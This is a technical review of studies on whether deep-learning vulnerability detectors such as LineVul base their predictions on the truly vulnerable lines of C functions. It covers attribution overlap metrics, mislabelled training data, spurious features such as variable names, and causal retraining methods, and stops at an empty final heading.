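Two studies from 2025 compared attribution scores for the same detector, LineVul, with the lines that a dataset records as vulnerable. Using Integrated Gradients, Pintore and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* (Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski, 2025) found that 62% of the vulnerable lines had positive scores. One detector can produce both results, and neither is far from what random scores would give. For a 20-line function with two vulnerable lines, the expected overlap with random scores is about 0.09, and about half of the vulnerable lines would have positive scores.

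### LineVul and BigVul

BigVul is a dataset of C and C++ functions that Fan, Li and colleagues (2020) describe in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*. They started from the CVE database, a public list of known vulnerabilities, and followed its links to the fixes in 348 open-source projects. For each fix, they compared the code before and after. They used the old versions of the repaired functions as vulnerable examples and other functions from the same projects as safe ones. Chrome, Linux and Android supplied 70% of the vulnerable functions.

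BigVul records a line as vulnerable if the fix changed it, and these lines serve as the ground truth. The next section covers whether they are the right lines. In the version of the dataset that both 2025 studies used, 10,900 of 188,636 functions are vulnerable. The median vulnerable function has 7% of its lines marked. A quarter have 2.5% or less marked, and another quarter have 20% or more.

Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022) introduced the detector in *LineVul*. They took CodeBERT, trained it further on 80% of BigVul, used 10% to choose the best version and tested that version on the remaining 10%. Of the functions that LineVul flagged, 97% were vulnerable (its precision, $P$), and it flagged 86% of the vulnerable functions (its recall, $R$). The F1 score combines the two:

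$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.97 \times 0.86}{0.97+0.86} = 0.91$$

The best of seven earlier detectors had an F1 of 0.35.

LineVul is trained on labels for whole functions. To find vulnerable lines, Fu and Tantithamthavorn add up the attention scores of each line's tokens, reasoning that the tokens which contribute most to a prediction are probably the vulnerable ones. However, as *X-LocVul* (2026) notes, good predictions for whole functions don't guarantee reliable localisation.

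### Detection Alignment

Pintore and colleagues measure the overlap between a map and the ground truth with a number they call Detection Alignment. Let $r_l$ be the score of line $l$ after rescaling to between 0 and 1, and let $g_l$ be 1 for a ground-truth line and 0 for any other. Then

$$\text{DA} = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

This is a version of the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number in either set. Here a line can belong partly to the set of highlighted lines. Because $g_l$ is always 0 or 1, the formula simplifies. If $G$ is the set of ground-truth lines and $|G|$ is their number,

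$$\text{DA} = \frac{\sum_{l \in G} r_l}{|G| + \sum_{l \notin G} r_l}$$

Scores on vulnerable lines raise the numerator, and scores on safe lines raise the denominator.

In the map of `read_name` from the start of this report, line 5, the `memcpy`, has a score of 0.62, and the other lines' scores add up to 1.73. If line 5 is the ground truth, the alignment is $0.62/2.35 = 0.26$. Swapping the scores of lines 4 and 5 would make `memcpy` the darkest line but raise the alignment to only $1/2.35 = 0.43$. A map can rank the vulnerable line first and still have an alignment well below 1, because the other lines have scores too.

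Pintore and colleagues trained each of three detectors on three datasets. LineVul and a second detector are built on CodeBERT, while CodeT5-Small is a small transformer with a different design. The datasets were BigVul, Devign and PrimeVul. Devign's creators searched GitHub for code changes with security-related keywords and labelled them by hand. According to earlier work that Pintore and colleagues cite, only 24% of Devign's "vulnerable" labels are accurate. PrimeVul merges several older datasets, including BigVul, and removes duplicates and wrong labels.

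Pintore and colleagues tested all the detectors on BigVul's test functions because their measure needs ground-truth lines. They scored each line in four ways, using first-layer attention, last-layer attention, AttnLRP and Integrated Gradients.

| Training set | Detector | F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | AttnLRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
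| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

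(The last four columns give the average alignment. LineVul trained on PrimeVul had an F1 below 0.01, so Pintore and colleagues left it out.)

LineVul trained on BigVul has an F1 of 0.91 and an alignment between 0.085 and 0.121. Pintore and colleagues conclude that most of the correct flags come from lines that are not vulnerable, and they suspect spurious correlations in the training data.

The Devign rows make that conclusion less secure. About 5.6% of the test functions are vulnerable, so a program that flagged every function would have an F1 of 0.106. The detectors trained on Devign do hardly better, with F1 scores of 0.10 to 0.13, yet their alignment is about the same as the accurate detectors' and in several cases higher. Perhaps none of these detectors relies much on the vulnerable lines, or perhaps most maps would have an alignment score of about 0.1 whatever the detector had learned.

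Rescaling, which could also have lowered the results, does not explain the low alignment. It can give a score of 0.5 to a line with no influence, and many such lines in a function make the denominator large. But when Pintore and colleagues repeated the calculation with absolute values, which removes this problem, the results were very close to the originals.

### The `strcpy` example

Pintore and colleagues illustrate the misalignment with a function called `path_name`. BigVul marks line 14, where `strcpy` copies a name into a buffer without checking that it fits. The detector correctly flagged the function, but the scores were highest on lines 1, 15, 17, 18 (which calls `memcpy`) and 19.

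The alignment was $0.3538/8.3921 = 0.042$. There was one ground-truth line, so `strcpy` had a score of 0.35 and the other lines' scores added up to 7.39. Even if `strcpy` had received the highest possible score and the other scores had stayed the same, the alignment would have been $1/8.3921$, or 0.12, which is no better than LineVul's average with first-layer attention.

To explain the highlight, Pintore and colleagues counted calls in Devign, the detector's training data. Among 10,018 vulnerable functions, 766 call `memcpy` and only 36 call `strcpy`. They suggest that the detector may have learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability. Supporting that inference would also require the counts for safe functions, which they don't give. If there were equally many safe functions and 766 of them also called `memcpy`, the call would carry no information about the label. If only 4 of them called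 `strcpy`, 90% of the functions calling it would be vulnerable, and `strcpy` would be the better clue despite being rarer.

The counts do support a different explanation, that 36 examples may have been too few for the detector to learn much about `strcpy`. The example is also atypical of the study's main result. It comes from the CodeBERT detector trained on Devign, with an F1 of 0.13, and the scores are first-layer attention weights, which are not specific to the "vulnerable" output. Rerunning the detector without line 18 would show whether `memcpy` was a cause of this prediction.

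### Vulnerable lines with positive scores

Al Debeyan and colleagues retrained LineVul on BigVul and got an F1 of 0.92, nearly the same as its developers got. The retrained model flagged 937 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions in the test set. For each of these 937, they computed Integrated Gradients scores for the tokens, summed the signed scores on each line, and counted a line as contributing to the prediction if its total was above zero. By this rule, 62% of the vulnerable lines contributed.

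The study states that in the other 38% of cases the predictions were not based on the vulnerable lines. But 38% is a share of lines, not of predictions. If a function has two vulnerable lines and only one has a positive total, the other counts as a miss, even though the first may have been enough to make the model flag the function. The claim requires the number of functions in which no vulnerable line had a positive total, which the study doesn't report.

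The percentages are also inconsistent. The abstract has 43% where the body has 38%, and the conclusion has 57% where the body has 62%. Since 43% and 57% add up to 100%, as do 38% and 62%, each pair may come from a different version of the analysis, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 62% figure is better supported because it appears in both the results text and a table.

In 39% of the 937 functions, at least one comment line had a positive total. Compilers discard comments, so a comment can't make a program exploitable, and any influence it has on the prediction is unrelated to the vulnerability. But a function could easily meet this condition by chance. If the signs of the totals were random, a function with one comment line would meet it half the time, and a function with three would meet it 87.5% of the time. Al Debeyan and colleagues don't say how many functions contain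 comments or how large the positive totals were. Deleting the comments and running the same detector again would have measured their effect directly.

What they did was change the dataset and train a new detector. They made three changes:

- They added the patched versions of vulnerable functions as safe examples. LineVul seemed to react to code such as memory management and input checks even where it was harmless, and the patched versions contain the same kinds of code.
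- They removed all comments.
- They dropped every vulnerable function that no longer differed from its patched version, because the fix had changed only comments. This reduced the number of vulnerable functions from 10,900 to 7,716.

F1 rose from 0.92 to 0.96, and the share of vulnerable lines with positive totals rose from 62% to 68%. *Towards robust software vulnerability detection* (Debeyan and Hall, 2025), a doctoral thesis on the same work, gives the new F1 as 0.97. The gain in F1 held over ten runs, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it.

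It is unclear whether the test set changed too. According to the method description, all models ran on the same test set, but in the results table LineVul was "evaluated on the original BigVul dataset and the cleaned version". If the researchers also cleaned the test functions, both numbers could have risen without any improvement in the detector. The cleaned test set would lack the functions whose fixes had changed only comments, which were presumably hard to recognise as vulnerable. It would also have fewer ground-truth lines, because some of the original ones were comments. The added patched functions would tend to lower the numbers, because they closely resemble vulnerable ones. Testing the old and new detectors on both test sets would separate the effects of changing the test set from any improvement in the detector. Further training runs would be needed to tell which of the three changes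 helped.

### Comparing the results with random scores

The 62% and the 0.1 measure different things. Al Debeyan and colleagues count a vulnerable line if its total score is above zero, regardless of how safe lines score. Detection Alignment depends on the size of the scores and falls with every highlight on a safe line.

Consider a function with 20 lines, two of them vulnerable. Suppose the signed totals range from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, both vulnerable lines have $0.1$, and the 18 safe lines average 0. By Al Debeyan and colleagues' measure, the result is 100%. Rescaling adds 0.5 to every total, so the vulnerable lines now have 0.6 each and the safe ones average 0.5. The alignment is

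$$\text{DA} = \frac{2 \times 0.6}{2 + 18 \times 0.5} = \frac{1.2}{11} \approx 0.11$$

The same map therefore gets a perfect result on one measure and 0.11 on the other.

Now suppose that the line scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The alignment is then about

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5}{2 + 18 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{11} \approx 0.09$$

and if each line's sign is also random, about half of the vulnerable lines have positive totals.

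| | Detection Alignment | Vulnerable lines with positive scores |
|---|---|---|
| LineVul with Integrated Gradients, as measured | 0.096 | 62% |
| 20-line function, random scores | 0.09 | 50% |
| 20-line function, vulnerable lines tied for first, other scores random | 0.18 | 100% |
| 20-line function, vulnerable lines tied for first, other scores averaging 0.1 | 0.53 | 100% |

The last two rows show that an average alignment near 0.1 is far too low for LineVul's maps to be concentrated on the ground-truth lines. But a map that puts both vulnerable lines at the top scores only twice the random result, at 0.18. Small differences on this scale can therefore matter a great deal, so it is important to know the chance level exactly.

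A single 20-line function isn't enough to establish that for the whole test set. If a fraction $p$ of a function's lines are vulnerable, random scores give an alignment of roughly $p/(1+p)$. This is 0.065 for BigVul's median function, which has 7% of its lines marked, and 0.024 and 0.17 at the lower and upper quartiles. LineVul's average of 0.096 could be above or below the chance level for these functions. Researchers could find out by shuffling the line scores within each function many times and recalculating the alignment, but neither study reports such a test.

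The comparison of 62% with 50% is also uncertain because positive and negative totals may not be equally common. When LineVul flags a function, its output is usually higher than for the baseline. By completeness, the scores then add up to a positive number, so positive totals may outnumber negative ones. If 13 of the 20 lines had positive totals, placing those totals at random would give them to 65% of the vulnerable lines on average, more than LineVul's 62%. Settling the comparison requires the share of safe lines with positive totals, which is missing.

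Al Debeyan and colleagues also tried DeepLIFT and a plain gradient method, but for LineVul both produced only positive scores. Either method would have counted 100% of the vulnerable lines as contributing, along with every safe line and every comment. A method that describes the detector more accurately wouldn't necessarily overlap better with the vulnerable lines. *Beyond Fidelity* (2024), covered in the next section, found little correlation between an explanation's fidelity and its coverage of vulnerable lines.

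### Missed and truncated functions

Al Debeyan and colleagues left out the functions that LineVul missed, while Pintore and colleagues included them and gave each an alignment of 0. In one of their examples, BigVul marks line 4 of a function that sets up memory for a device as vulnerable, but the detector misses the function and its attention is mostly on line 8. Because the detector missed the function, the alignment would have been 0 even if all the attention had been on line 4.

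The average alignment is therefore the recall multiplied by the average over the flagged functions. This makes little difference for LineVul. If its recall was 0.86, as Fu and Tantithamthavorn reported, an overall alignment of 0.096 corresponds to an average of 0.11 over the functions it flagged. But a detector that misses most vulnerabilities could have a low average even if its maps were excellent.

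Missed functions can't fully explain the tiny values in the PrimeVul rows. An F1 of 0.17 requires a recall of at least $0.17/(2-0.17)$, or about 9%, so the CodeBERT detector trained on PrimeVul must have flagged at least that share of the vulnerable functions. The average alignment for those flagged functions must have been below 0.002 on all four measures, which is far lower than random scores would probably give. Pintore and colleagues don't explain this, and until someone does, these rows are weak evidence about where the detector's highlights fall.

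Truncation affects both studies. LineVul has CodeBERT's limit of 510 tokens of code (512 with two special markers), and Pintore and colleagues report that 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions are longer than that. A line beyond the cut has no score, but a ground-truth line there still counts in the denominator of the alignment. If one of two vulnerable lines is beyond the cut, the alignment can't exceed 0.5, and if both are, it must be 0.

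Al Debeyan and colleagues find that 69% of BigVul's vulnerable lines (68% elsewhere in the paper) are beyond the first 512 tokens, where LineVul can't process them. This is hard to reconcile with their main result. If the same share applied to the 937 flagged functions, at most 31% of the vulnerable lines could have positive totals, half of the 62% they report. They may have excluded the unprocessed lines from the count, or the flagged functions may have far fewer of them than the dataset as a whole, but they don't specify. If they excluded them, the 62% applies only to vulnerable lines that LineVul could process.

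To test whether a longer input would help, they also replaced CodeBERT with LongCoder, a pretrained model that can read up to 4,096 tokens, though memory limits kept them to 1,024. On the original data, recall rose from 0.88 to 0.93 and F1 from 0.92 to 0.94. On the cleaned data, F1 was 0.96 with either model. LongCoder differs from CodeBERT in more than input length, so the extra tokens may not account for the whole gain.

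Truncation also makes it possible to test, without attribution scores, whether the vulnerable lines caused a flag. Al Debeyan and colleagues' LineVul missed 118 vulnerable functions. Even if all 118 were among the 426 that exceed the 510-token limit, it correctly flagged at least 308 functions from truncated input. When all of a function's ground-truth lines come after the first 510 tokens, they can't have caused the flag, so something earlier in the function must have. Neither study reports how many functions this applies to.

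## Does a misplaced highlight show that the detector learned the wrong thing?

When a detector correctly flags a function but its highlights miss the recorded vulnerable lines, there are four possible explanations:

- The detector relies on a spurious feature, one that is correlated with the label in the data but doesn't make code vulnerable.
- The attribution method misreports what the detector relies on.
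- The recorded lines are wrong or incomplete.
- The highlighted line is harmless in itself, but a reader needs it to judge whether another line is dangerous.

Only reliance on a spurious feature would mean that the detector learned the wrong thing. A low overlap is compatible with all four explanations, so it takes further tests to tell them apart. For `read_name`, they might look like this:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
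|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature | Rename `log_debug` throughout the program, which leaves the overflow as it was | The prediction changes |
| Misreporting method | Replace line 4 with other harmless code and rerun the detector | The prediction stays the same |
| Wrong or incomplete lines | Trigger the overflow and find which edit stops it | The edit is not on a recorded line |
| Needed context | Enlarge the array on line 3 until no packet can overflow it | The prediction changes to "not vulnerable" |

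The last test concerns line 3, `char name[32]`, which scored 0.34. A patch that adds a length check does not change line 3, so a dataset built from patches would not record it. But the overflow depends on the number 32, and a careful reviewer would want that line highlighted.

A misplaced highlight can have several causes at once. For example, wrong labels in the training data may cause the detector to learn a spurious feature, which the attribution method then represents inaccurately.

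### How many of the labels are right?

BigVul assumes that every function changed by a security fix was vulnerable before the fix. To check this, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, had two security researchers spend more than 150 hours reading the patches for 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three datasets. Of the 100 from BigVul, 39 were the source of a vulnerability. Among the other 61 functions, 13 came from patches that were not security fixes. Another 29 had changed only to accommodate a repair elsewhere, such as an extra argument in a call, and 19 had unrelated changes, such as new comments or spacing.

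Other audits got different numbers, largely because they used different standards. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) accepted a label if the code was relevant to the reported vulnerability. *DiverseVul* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, rejected a label if the vulnerability was spread over several functions. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, had a language-model agent rebuild the old software, construct an input to trigger the suspected fault, and run that input on the versions before and after the fix.

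| Audit | BigVul labels upheld | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* | 54% | 80% | – |
| *DiverseVul* | 25% | – | 60% |
| Risse and colleagues | 39% | 47% | 65% |
| Zhang and Chen, on the functions from Risse and colleagues' sample that the agent could decide | 52% | – | 68% |

Zhang and Chen's agent confirmed 57% of the 35,849 vulnerable labels in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, rejected 19% and left nearly all the rest undecided. It disagreed with Risse and colleagues on 21 of the 92 BigVul functions it could decide, and in 17 of these it confirmed the vulnerable label on a function the human reviewers had called secure. This is partly because the agent accepted any real defect in the function, even if it was not the one in the vulnerability report.

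One of their cases closely resembles `read_name`. A fix to the compression library zstd changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. One of them stored a byte without first checking that the output buffer had room. The agent found an input that made the library write one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, and adding the missing check stopped it. In the other three functions, the fix only added debugging log calls, so a detector trained on these labels is trained on three harmless functions marked as vulnerable.

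The audits covered whole functions rather than individual lines, but if a function isn't vulnerable, none of its recorded lines can be correct. This makes low overlap on BigVul hard to interpret. Suppose 39% of the labels are right and a detector's maps always rank the true vulnerable lines first, with random scores for all other lines. For the 20-line functions in the previous section, the average alignment would be about $0.39 \times 0.18 + 0.61 \times 0.09 = 0.13$, compared with 0.09 for random maps. LineVul's results were between 0.085 and 0.121.

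Wrong labels also affect the detectors. When Zhang and Chen tested five trained detectors on BigVul with corrected labels, F1 fell for all five, by 0.04 to 0.27. Retraining on corrected labels raised F1 for four of them. The corrected test set also has fewer functions and a different proportion of vulnerable ones, so not all of the change is due to the labels.

### Code that is missing

A missing check has no tokens to highlight, so even a perfect detector's map can't mark it. Let $m = 1$ if a function copies data into a buffer, and let $c = 1$ if it first checks the length. A detector that flags exactly the unchecked copies computes

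$$f(m, c) = m(1 - c)$$

For `read_name`, $m = 1$ and $c = 0$, so the output is 1. Integrated Gradients with the baseline $(0, 0)$ gives the `memcpy` call a score of 1 and the check a score of 0, because $c$ has the same value in the input and the baseline. The whole score therefore goes to a call that the repair would not change.

If the baseline is the patched function, $(1, 1)$, the scores are reversed, with 0 for the copy and 1 for the check. These scores describe the fault correctly, but only because the formula has a variable for the check. For a real detector, one could line up the two versions by inserting padding where the check should be, but this requires already having the patch.

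Datasets have a similar difficulty when a fix only adds lines. No line of the old version changed, so researchers need another rule for choosing the ground truth. For BigVul, *Beyond Fidelity* counts both deleted lines and lines connected to the change by data or control dependencies as vulnerable. If a programmer adds the length check directly after line 3 of `read_name`, lines 4 to 6 run only if the check passes, so under a broad reading of this rule the harmless log call would count as a vulnerable line.

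*How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models* (2023) gives another example of missing code, from a driver (CVE-2019-19079) that allocates memory but returns without releasing it if a copy fails. The example also shows why one function may not be enough to identify a fault, since a reader can't rule out from this code alone that the copying function releases the memory when it fails.

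### How much can one function reveal?

For all 151 truly vulnerable functions in Risse and colleagues' sample, reviewers needed information from outside the function to establish that it was vulnerable. For 98% of the functions, the two reviewers agreed on whether outside information was needed. Most often they needed to know what another function does or what values the arguments can take. For example, a function in the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite divides by `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero, and whether it can be zero depends on the function's callers.

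Researchers have begun to address this problem. *SecVulEval* (2025) records the outside variables and functions a reader needs to understand each vulnerability. However, *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) finds that simply adding surrounding code to the input is not an effective solution.

A detector can't be certain that an unchecked copy is exploitable without seeing the callers, but the copy is still evidence, and good evidence can produce good predictions. So Risse and colleagues are too quick to argue that if functions alone don't contain enough information, detectors must owe their high scores to spurious correlations. Their other experiment is more persuasive. They trained a simple classifier only on how many times each word occurs in a function, and it performed comparably to the best detectors. Word counts don't show whether a length check comes before or after a copy, so a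 model can score well on these datasets without that information. However, the experiment doesn't show that LineVul makes its predictions this way.

Harmless context is a better explanation for misplaced highlights if they at least fall on operations that could go wrong. Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023) listed such operations in *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*: memory allocation and release, string copying, array indexing, pointer use and arithmetic. For four transformer detectors and four datasets, they averaged the results from four attribution methods. They then selected as many top-scoring tokens as there were tokens in the listed operations, and measured the overlap between the two sets with the Jaccard index. The median overlap was between 10% and 20%. A static analyser (a program that searches code for bugs without running it) had also reported some paths as faulty,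 and the overlap with those paths was 5% or less.

These figures are hard to judge without a comparison with random scores. If a fraction $q$ of the tokens belongs to the listed operations, a random selection of the same size overlaps with them by about $q/(2-q)$. Chance alone would therefore give an overlap of about 10% if $q$ were 18%, and about 20% if $q$ were 33%.

Steenhoek and colleagues also copied the listed operations to the beginning of each input and retrained the detectors. This raised the overlap by between 36% and 111%, perhaps partly because highlights on the copies also counted as correct. F1 improved in 11 of 16 cases, by up to 9.6 points, but greater overlap doesn't guarantee a better detector. For CodeBERT on Devign, F1 fell from 56.9 to 53.5 even though the overlap had increased.

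### Testing ten explanation methods

*Beyond Fidelity* avoids some of BigVul's problems by also using SARD, a collection of mostly artificial test programs with known faults. The study covers three detectors that process code as a sequence of tokens and four that process it as a graph, in which the nodes are mostly statements and the edges are the dependencies between them. It applies ten explanation methods, five to each kind of detector, counting the two versions of DeepLIFT separately.

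They measured fidelity by masking the highest-scoring tokens or nodes and recording how far the probability of "vulnerable" fell. To measure coverage, they calculated the fraction of the vulnerability-related code that the method had selected:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|s^e \cap s^v|}{|s^v|}$$

Here $s^e$ is the set of tokens or nodes that the explanation selects, and $s^v$ is the set that lies on the relevant lines. They calculated this separately for triggering lines, where the fault happens, and fixing lines, which the repair changes. In one SARD program, line 3 creates a 50-byte array and line 9 copies 99 bytes into it. Line 9 is the triggering line, and lines 3 to 5, which set up the array, are the fixing lines.

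High fidelity did not imply good coverage. GNNExplainer searches for the most influential parts of a graph. When it was applied to the detector IVDetect on SARD, fidelity was 74% to 92%, while coverage was 7% to 64% for triggering lines and 18% to 66% for fixing lines. Some of the spread in coverage is probably because the number of selected nodes varied from one to seven, and selecting more nodes can only increase coverage.

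The study also includes the random comparison that was missing from the LineVul studies. The results for LIME, with seven tokens selected, show the contrast especially well:

| Detector | Dataset | Fidelity: LIME | Fidelity: random | Fixing-line coverage: LIME | Coverage: random | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenLSTM | SARD | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| SySeVR | SARD | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
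| VulDeePecker | SARD | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| TokenLSTM | BigVul | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| SySeVR | BigVul | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| VulDeePecker | BigVul | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

In the last row, masking LIME's seven tokens lowers the probability by 0.39 on average, while masking seven random tokens lowers it by 0.01. LIME's tokens therefore strongly affect the detector, but they cover the fixing lines no better than random tokens do. This counts against misreporting as the main explanation, at least for LIME. Masking can produce unnatural inputs, but masking random tokens had almost no effect.

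For graph-based detectors, every method usually covered triggering lines worse than random except GradCAM, which scores nodes using gradients and the network's internal features. One reason may be that triggering lines appear in both the vulnerable program and its repaired version, so they don't help a detector tell the two apart. This can't explain why coverage of the fixing lines was also poor.

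### Changing what the detector learned

If a misplaced highlight reflects what the detector learned, retraining the detector on better data should move it. *Beyond Fidelity* selected pairs of vulnerable and repaired SARD functions that differed almost only in the lines that fixed the vulnerability. It retrained several detectors on these pairs and kept three whose accuracy stayed close to the originals'.

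GradCAM's coverage of the fixing lines rose from 0.40 to 0.68 for the graph-based detector ReVeal, with seven nodes selected. For TokenLSTM, SHAP's coverage rose from 0.21 to 0.34, and LIME, LRP and gradient times input improved by 0.05 or 0.06. So the detectors caused at least some of the earlier misplacement. But the new training sets were also much smaller, so removing irrelevant differences was not the only change.

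The same experiment provides evidence against some of the methods. For the original ReVeal, coverage was 0.73 with GNN-LRP, a version of LRP for graphs, and 0.40 with GradCAM. The detector and the functions were the same, so this difference comes from the methods. After retraining, PGExplainer's coverage fell from 0.65 to 0.50 while GradCAM's rose. The researchers say both the detectors and the methods could cause the remaining irrelevant highlights, and they don't try to separate their effects.

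They also masked random sets of one to three tokens or nodes, 100 sets for each correctly flagged sample. Among the sets that removed the flag, the share containing nothing from a triggering or fixing line ranged from 43% to 90% across the seven detectors on the full datasets, and from 26% to 52% in the retraining experiment.

These percentages are less damning than they look, because much of a function is unrelated to its vulnerability. If a tenth of the nodes are on the relevant lines, a random pair of nodes misses those lines 81% of the time. A share of 81% would then mean that irrelevant code was as likely to remove the flag as relevant code, and 43% would mean that relevant code was much more influential. The results show that masking irrelevant code can reverse a prediction, but they don't show how often it does, because they exclude sets that left the flag in place.

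### Repaired code that detectors still flag

A more direct test is to repair the program and see whether the flag disappears. For each of six types of weakness, *Beyond Fidelity* repaired 100 functions that the detectors had correctly flagged, using fixes that differed from SARD's. SARD repairs the 50-byte array above by enlarging it to 100 bytes, but the function could also be repaired by shrinking the source or copying only 50 bytes.

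The detectors recognised only 10% to 32% of these repaired functions as safe, which was 55% to 87% worse than their results on SARD's own fixes. They had apparently learned what SARD's repairs look like rather than what makes a copy safe. The researchers used only words already in the dataset, so unfamiliar vocabulary does not explain the drop.

In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of test with a framework called VIPer. They used SARD's annotations to derive rules for ten vulnerability features, such as writing $n$ bytes to a buffer of length less than $n$. Two of the rules depend on missing code, since they apply when a program never checks whether an array index is negative.

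VIPer makes two kinds of edits to a vulnerable program. A feature-preserving edit, such as increasing $n$ by one, keeps the fault, so a good detector should still flag the program. A feature-eliminating edit, such as enlarging the buffer to $n$ bytes, removes the fault, so the detector should stop flagging it. On average, five detectors trained on SARD changed their predictions after only about 2% of the preserving edits, but kept them after about 84% of the eliminating edits.

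A program that flagged everything would have a rate of 0%, so the 2% is not evidence that the detectors recognise the faults. LineVul behaved like such a program, since no edit of either kind changed its prediction for any of the ten features. DeepWukong did best on eliminating edits that correct a buffer size. It changed its prediction for 32% of them when the program had miscalculated the size and 48% when the program had used the size of the source buffer, but only 5% when the size was off by one.

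This evidence has limits. An eliminating edit may change only one number, and a detector could miss that change even if it had learned something about buffers. The researchers checked the edits by hand in only 363 of 6,525 files. Both repair experiments also used SARD, whose artificial programs are more repetitive than real software.

VIPer's tests of spurious features also used SARD. In one test, inserting `if(0==1) return;` at the start of every function, which doesn't change how the program runs, reduced recall by 29% for DeepWukong and 21% for ReVeal, so they missed vulnerabilities they had previously found. Das and colleagues noticed that 326 SARD files "fix" a vulnerability by adding a condition that can never be true, such as `5!=5`, and they suggest that the detectors learned to treat such conditions as a sign of safety. DeepDFA, which uses only information about how data flows through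 a function, was almost unaffected.

### Misleading names

Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, tested spurious features on real software. They found the variable names that occurred most often in the vulnerable training functions but never in the safe ones, and vice versa. In one test, they renamed the variables in each test function with names from the opposite class. In another, they inserted calls to functions typical of the opposite class inside blocks that never run, so neither edit changed what the program does.

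In one example, CodeBERT gave a function with a memory leak a 0.95 probability of being vulnerable. After the researchers renamed `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, the probability was 0.23. The table shows the F1 scores for two of their three detectors:

| Edit to the test functions | CodeBERT, Devign | CodeBERT, BigVul | UniXcoder, Devign | UniXcoder, BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
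| None | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Random variable names | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Five commonest names from the opposite class | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Random code that never runs | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Calls from the opposite class that never run | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Both opposite-class edits | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The random edits are controls, and they show that the detectors are not confused by just any unfamiliar name or extra block of code. Random renaming removes whatever information was in the original names but reduces F1 by at most 0.04, so most correct predictions don't seem to need those names. Names from the opposite class can still outweigh the rest of the function. The researchers used the true labels to choose the most misleading names, so the large drops measure how far names can mislead a detector, not how much it relies on them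 in ordinary use.

LineVul may also rely on code layout, a spurious feature because spacing rarely affects whether a C program is exploitable. LineVul had an F1 of 0.91 on BigVul, but when Steenhoek and colleagues replaced all spacing with single spaces and retrained it on the same split, its F1 was 0.39. However, the training may have differed in other ways, and Das and colleagues found that re-indenting code reduced LineVul's precision and recall by less than 1% on SARD. Training LineVul with and without the original spacing, and with everything else the same, would show whether the change in spacing caused the drop in F1.

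### Training a detector to ignore names

Rahman and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of names. They assume that a hidden factor, such as a programmer's habits, affects both the names in a function and its chance of being vulnerable. An inexperienced programmer might often write `myvar` and also make more mistakes, which would make `myvar` a useful clue but not a cause. If $M$ stands for the spurious features, they estimate the effect of the code $x$ on the label $Y$ by averaging over $M$:

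$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_M P(Y \mid x, M)\, P(M)$$

This is an example of backdoor adjustment, a standard way to remove the influence of a common cause by holding certain variables fixed and averaging over their values.

During training, the method, CausalVul, pairs each function with another that has the same label and shares its spurious names or calls. The classifier receives the full representation of the first function and an early-layer representation of the second, which is meant to carry the names. To make a prediction, CausalVul combines the new function with each of 40 randomly chosen training functions and averages the results, which should cancel out the influence of the training functions' names.

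On unedited test functions, the best version raised CodeBERT's F1 from 0.61 to 0.66 on Devign and from 0.38 to 0.41 on BigVul. With misleading calls inserted, it raised UniXcoder's F1 from 0.35 to 0.57 on Devign, but only from 0.09 to 0.14 on BigVul. With misleading names and calls together, CodeBERT's F1 on BigVul rose from 0.06 to 0.07. With misleading calls, two versions of the method lowered GraphCodeBERT's F1 on Devign from 0.47 to 0.35 and 0.39.

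The largest relative improvement, described as 200%, came from training UniXcoder on BigVul and testing it on Devign, where F1 rose from 0.07 to 0.21. About half of Devign's functions are labelled vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 of about 0.65. The method reduces the influence of some misleading features, but these results don't show that the resulting predictions are based on the causes of vulnerabilities. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the original representation has already learned the causal features, and that they aren't sure it has.

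### Which explanations does the evidence support?

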